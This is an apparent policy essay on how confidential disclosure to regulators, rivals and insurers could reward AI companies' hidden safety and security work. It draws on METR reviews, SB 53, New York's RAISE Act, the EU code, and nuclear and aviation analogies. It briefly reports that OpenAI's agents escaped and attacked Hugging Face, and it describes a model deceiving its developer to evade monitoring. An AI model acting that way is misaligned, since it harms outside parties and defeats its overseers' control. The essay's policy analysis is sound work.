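METR nevertheless had two security incidents in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers stole a key that gave access to an AI company's models, then spent three weeks using credits worth about $600,000. The company had supplied the credits free, so METR lost no money directly, but the lack of a bill may have made the theft easier to miss. In the other incident, in May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems.

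METR disclosed both incidents on August 31 and found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information. The stolen key worked only on public models, so its theft was mainly a theft of computing power. It doesn't show that companies were wrong to trust METR with their secrets, but a thief who got further could have learnt about several companies at once.

METR's security staff do hidden work too, and donors may find it less appealing than a new study of AI progress. As evaluators gain access to more secrets, they will have to spend more to protect them. If they don't, companies will have a good excuse to share less.

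### Has a review changed anyone's spending?

Reviews have changed what companies write. Anthropic revised its 2025 report after METR's questions and corrected some of the faults in the report's reasoning. On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its latest findings, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so it didn't concede METR's point about the models it had in July.

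Reviews have also found problems that companies could spend money to fix. METR reports that evaluators with inside access have found gaps in companies' monitoring that outsiders could not have seen. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring, which suggests that managers found the last one useful.

However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly attributed a larger safety budget or a new team to a review. OpenAI's biggest known increases in monitoring came after its agents escaped. A review might have strengthened the case for that spending inside the company, but the escapes alone are enough to explain it.

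The evaluations could have had larger effects inside the companies than the public record suggests. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how METR studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, then gave each company a private report. The companies could approve which of their non-public evidence METR used in public. A manager may have read her company's private report and hired five people the next week. She would have had little reason to announce this, since readers would learn that something had been wrong.

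The reviews are also poorly suited to changing budgets. METR mostly reviews whether a model is dangerous and whether the company has argued its case well. A company whose current models can't do much harm can satisfy METR on both points even if its monitoring team is overworked. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on model alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they will probably reveal little about whether the company could stop a state from stealing its weights.

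In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents and share those records with reviewers. The next review could make the effect on spending easier to see by reporting whether Anthropic did this, how many staff it assigned and how long the work took. Publishing these details would not help an attacker. It would credit the people who did the work and show whether an evaluator's recommendation can lead to spending before an incident does.

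## Can confidential disclosure to regulators, rivals or insurers reward this work?

An evaluator's recommendation is more likely to change a budget if someone who matters to the company sees the result and responds to it. This can happen without publication if the company discloses the result confidentially to a recipient such as a regulator, a rival or an insurer. In return, a regulator can be more lenient with a company it trusts, a rival can share its own discoveries, and an insurer can charge a lower premium.

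The reward has to depend on the quality of the work, though. An insurer that charges every AI company the same premium gives managers no reason to hire another security engineer.

### What companies must tell regulators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

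Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company whose best model was stolen by a foreign state might have nothing to report for years. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so SB 53 may not have required a report unless they had deceived OpenAI in this way.

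The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines incidents in the same way but gives a company only 72 hours to report one, starting when the company has good reason to believe that it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, as closer to California's law than the original. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

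The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) requires much more from companies that sign its safety and security chapter. By the time a company puts a model on the market, it must normally give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report lists all the measures that protect the model, compares them with guidance such as RAND's, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also contains all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

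| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | A full Model Report for each model, with updates at least every six months for the most capable ones |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
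| Who may read them | Officials who need to know; incident reports may also go to legislators, the governor and federal or state agencies | Authorised officials, and other agencies at the office's discretion | The AI Office and, for incidents, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |

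The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. Both American laws exempt such reports from public-records requests. The EU AI Act's confidentiality rule (*Article 78*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code.

### Does good work earn anything from them?

California's law mentions the aim to "recognize leading safety practices", but none of its provisions rewards a company for having them. It also encourages companies to publish more than the industry's best practice requires, without rewarding those that do. It penalizes companies for missing reports, misleading statements and broken promises. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* explains that the commitments in a company's published safety framework are legally binding. But the law treats a company that does far more than it promised the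 same as one that does only what it promised.

The deadlines may put careful companies at a slight disadvantage. They start when a company discovers an incident, or at least has reason to believe one has occurred. A company with good monitoring will discover more incidents, so it will file more reports and face more questions, while a company that barely looks can truthfully report nothing. On California's incident form, companies have to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, but they don't have to say how quickly staff noticed the problem or how well they contained it.

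The EU code comes closer to rewarding hidden safety work. It commits boards to checking whether the people who manage serious risks have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The Model Report must also describe the resources available to the company's internal testers, so an official who compared several reports could see if one company's testers had half the computing power of another's. Officials could also check some of what companies report, because a 2026 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission request as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have.

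In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises "increased trust" to companies that follow the code and says that others may face more requests for information and access. Under *Article 101*, the Commission must also consider commitments made in the code when it sets a fine, though the rule doesn't specify how much they should affect the amount.

Even a modest discount could be valuable. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a $2 billion fine, roughly the maximum for Anthropic at its recent revenue pace. If the Commission would reduce the fine by a fifth for good, well-documented safety work, that work would save the company an average of $20 million a year, enough to employ 20 engineers at $1 million each. It is not yet known whether the Commission will be this lenient, but its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may give the first indication.

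The code also promises trust for meeting its requirements, rather than for exceeding them. Its definition of a non-state attacker closely matches the attacker in RAND's SL3. A company that paid for SL4 could describe the extra protection in its Model Report, but the code promises nothing more in return.

### What rivals can trade

A successful attack that is too dangerous to publish can be very useful to a rival whose model has the same weakness. The rival also has experts who can judge the finding. Rivals could therefore reward internal red-teaming more than anyone else would.

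AI companies have a channel for confidential disclosure to rivals in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony to Congress by its director, Meserole (2026). The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that in March 2025 all its members at the time signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information.

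The agreement covers information about flaws in models and safeguards, threats such as a group trying to steal weights, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for this information, all for safety and security. A company may use a rival's report to repair its filters, improve its monitoring or design a better test, but not to build a more attractive product.

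Only the outline of how members have used the agreement is known. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's progress update after the first year, reports that members exchanged information about security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The Forum also used the shared material to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The update credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but does not give the number of reports, an example of a repaired flaw or a breakdown by company.

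An online commentary titled *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies copying their models by training on the outputs. These methods might also catch more dangerous misuse, but the three companies had an obvious commercial reason to stop the copying anyway.

It is also unclear how strongly the exchange rewards a contributor. Suppose six companies each find ten serious flaws a year that also affect the others. If everyone shares, each company knows of 60 flaws after finding only ten itself. But a company that keeps its own ten secret also knows of all 60, and one that abolishes its red team still learns of 50. Unless members notice who contributes and withhold findings from those who don't, sharing could make it easier to spend less on red-teaming. That might be good for safety overall, since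 six teams would waste less time finding the same flaws, but it wouldn't reward the teams that do the work.

The Frontier Model Forum worries more about companies that stay silent out of fear. It warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants expect regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It asks governments not to require companies to report something because they shared it in an exchange. The request is reasonable for near misses, though the companies that would have to file the reports also benefit from having fewer duties.

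### Why self-driving car companies keep their crash data

Competition can prevent this kind of exchange even when it would save lives. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines why self-driving car companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes with each other, researchers or regulators. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of such companies who worked with these records.

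They found two obstacles that earlier research had missed. The first is that companies spend a lot of money collecting and preparing the data, and a well-chosen set of crashes reveals much of what a company has learnt about making its cars safer. Sharing the data was politically difficult even between teams in the same company. The second is that companies see safety knowledge as a competitive edge and treat it as private rather than public.

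Sandhaus and colleagues suggest deciding openly which safety knowledge should be public and which a company may keep private, building tools that make sharing easier, and helping companies with the cost of preparing data. Their interviews are good evidence that these motives exist, but twelve people are too few to show how common they are across the industry.

AI companies probably have less reason to keep to themselves what they know about protecting model weights, because customers pay little to keep strangers safe. Monitoring is closer to the car example, because a technique that stops a model from embarrassing its customers or stealing from them helps to sell the model.

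### Inspections that only the industry sees

American nuclear power companies have run a system of confidential credit for more than four decades. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year to inspect every plant and raise standards. Joseph Rees tells INPO's early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

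Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to a plant for around two weeks. Some of them are on loan from other power companies. They watch operators and mechanics at work, interview staff, and compare what they see with INPO's standards. The team then presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the report or the rating.

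INPO does show the ratings to the other chief executives. In Rees's account, it gathered them once a year and displayed each company's results by name. Executives with poor ratings found this deeply embarrassing because their peers understood what the numbers meant. A maintenance manager whose work the public would never notice could therefore make her chief executive look good or bad to the colleagues he most wanted to impress.

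Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells nuclear plants much of their property insurance, also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The industry owns the company jointly, and the company requires its members to belong to INPO. Because the members pay for one another's accidents, they have good reason to want the ratings to be accurate.

Safety improved a great deal over INPO's first two decades. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By 2000 the figure was below one. Over the same period, average output rose from 56% to 88% of the plants' theoretical maximum.

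INPO very probably caused some of this improvement, but not all of it, and nobody can say how much. Every nuclear power company joined, so there is no comparison group. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In the late 1990s, many plants began selling electricity in competitive markets, where reliability paid better. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked this change and the accompanying mergers to a 10% improvement in operating performance.

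Private criticism from industry peers had little effect on the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania until a regulator stopped the plant from earning money. INPO, the industry's own safety body, had criticised the plant privately for years. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the management in a harsh letter, and the company's chief executive left in 1988.

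AI companies lack several of the conditions that made INPO work. In 1979 most American power companies were regional monopolies, so they could let another company's engineers watch their staff without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic for two weeks would learn a lot about how a direct competitor trains its models.

Nuclear companies also suffer when another company has an accident. A second meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Under federal law, a serious accident at any plant can leave each company owing more than $150 million for every reactor it operates. But an AI company owes nothing when thieves steal a rival's weights, and might gain some of the rival's customers.

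Safer operation usually made nuclear plants more profitable, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity. But tighter security for model weights tends to slow AI development. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would therefore have to persuade chief executives to give up revenue. It would also have no regulator to back it with the clear power to close a company that ignored its advice.

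### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation's system is easier to copy because it relies on reports rather than inspections. In late 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

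The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes the names and publishes reports in a searchable database. It has received well over a million reports, though this is better evidence of pilots' trust in the system than of improvements in safety.

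INPO keeps its findings inside the industry, while NASA shares what went wrong and hides only who made the mistake. NASA's approach would suit errors in setting up tests, like those AI companies and their testers made in 2026. A quick confidential warning after the first mistake might have led the others to check their own connections.

Removing names works less well with only a handful of leading AI companies, because readers could often guess which one had the problem. AI staff also lack the clear protection that pilots have. SB 53 protects safety employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large companies to give them an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach directors every quarter. An engineer who describes an ordinary near miss to people at another company has no such protection.

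### What an insurer would pay for

The leading AI developers can't yet count on insurance to reward them, because insurers are still deciding whether to cover them. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. The next month the paper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to use new standard wordings from the data company Verisk to exclude harm from generative AI.

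That month Brundage and colleagues urged governments to quickly allow or refuse the exclusions insurers had requested. They also want governments to buy AI only from frontier companies with explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if more companies needed such cover. That firm and a few others already sell policies for AI failures, but mostly to businesses that use AI or build products on it. These policies give a bank, for example, some protection against a chatbot's mistakes, but they don't reward the AI developer's security team.

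Even a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout would correct only part of the externality. In the earlier theft example, a company has a 10% chance of a theft that would cost it $2 billion and strangers $18 billion. If the law required the company to carry $500 million of insurance for harm to strangers, this premium would be $50 million. If the company then spent $50 million on security and cut the chance of theft to 5%, the premium would fall to $25 million.

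This discount raises the company's best security budget from $50 million to about $62 million. The best budget for society is still about $266 million, because the insurer has no reason to care about the $17.5 billion of losses to strangers that it doesn't cover. A legal requirement to insure the full $18 billion would close the gap in theory, but insurers would be very unlikely to sell that much cover for a risk with almost no history of claims.

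Insurers are particularly wary of covering attacks by states. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from specialised cyber policies. Insurance may therefore reward monitoring for common fraud, which produces enough claims for insurers to learn from, more than the protection that separates SL3 from SL5. Insurance could also make companies less careful if insurers can't check their work. An insurer would need something like INPO's ratings, and a thorough audit of the whole company is the nearest equivalent AI developers could realistically offer.

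### Does secrecy let companies escape judgement?

Critics of confidential disclosure can point to how these laws changed before they passed. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

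New York's law changed in a similar way. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The original bill would also have let the attorney general read each company's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In both states, the final law let companies keep more information private and set lower penalties than the original bill.

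Critics can also point to the nuclear industry. A group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the regulator, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep them secret. People who lived beside a reactor therefore had to rely on others to read the reports.

Defenders of secrecy reply that a company would shorten its list of successful attacks, or stop keeping one, if it expected the list to be published. The court accepted a similar argument about INPO, reasoning that companies would give the regulator less information if they couldn't rely on it to keep that information confidential. SB 53 also states that making incident reports public could threaten public safety or hamper the response.

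This reply is convincing for attack methods and the layout of a company's defences, but much weaker for basic facts, such as whether a named company filed its reports on time, how many incidents it reported and how quickly it noticed them. Both states plan yearly public incident reports, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. These will contain only anonymised totals, so readers won't be able to tell which companies were careful, and those companies won't get public credit.

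Regulators could fix this without releasing the reports. The AI Office already receives enough detail to judge a company's security, so it could publish a short verdict, like an auditor's summary, on each company that signed the code. The company's engineers would get some recognition, and the public could hold the AI Office responsible if it praised a company that turned out to be careless.
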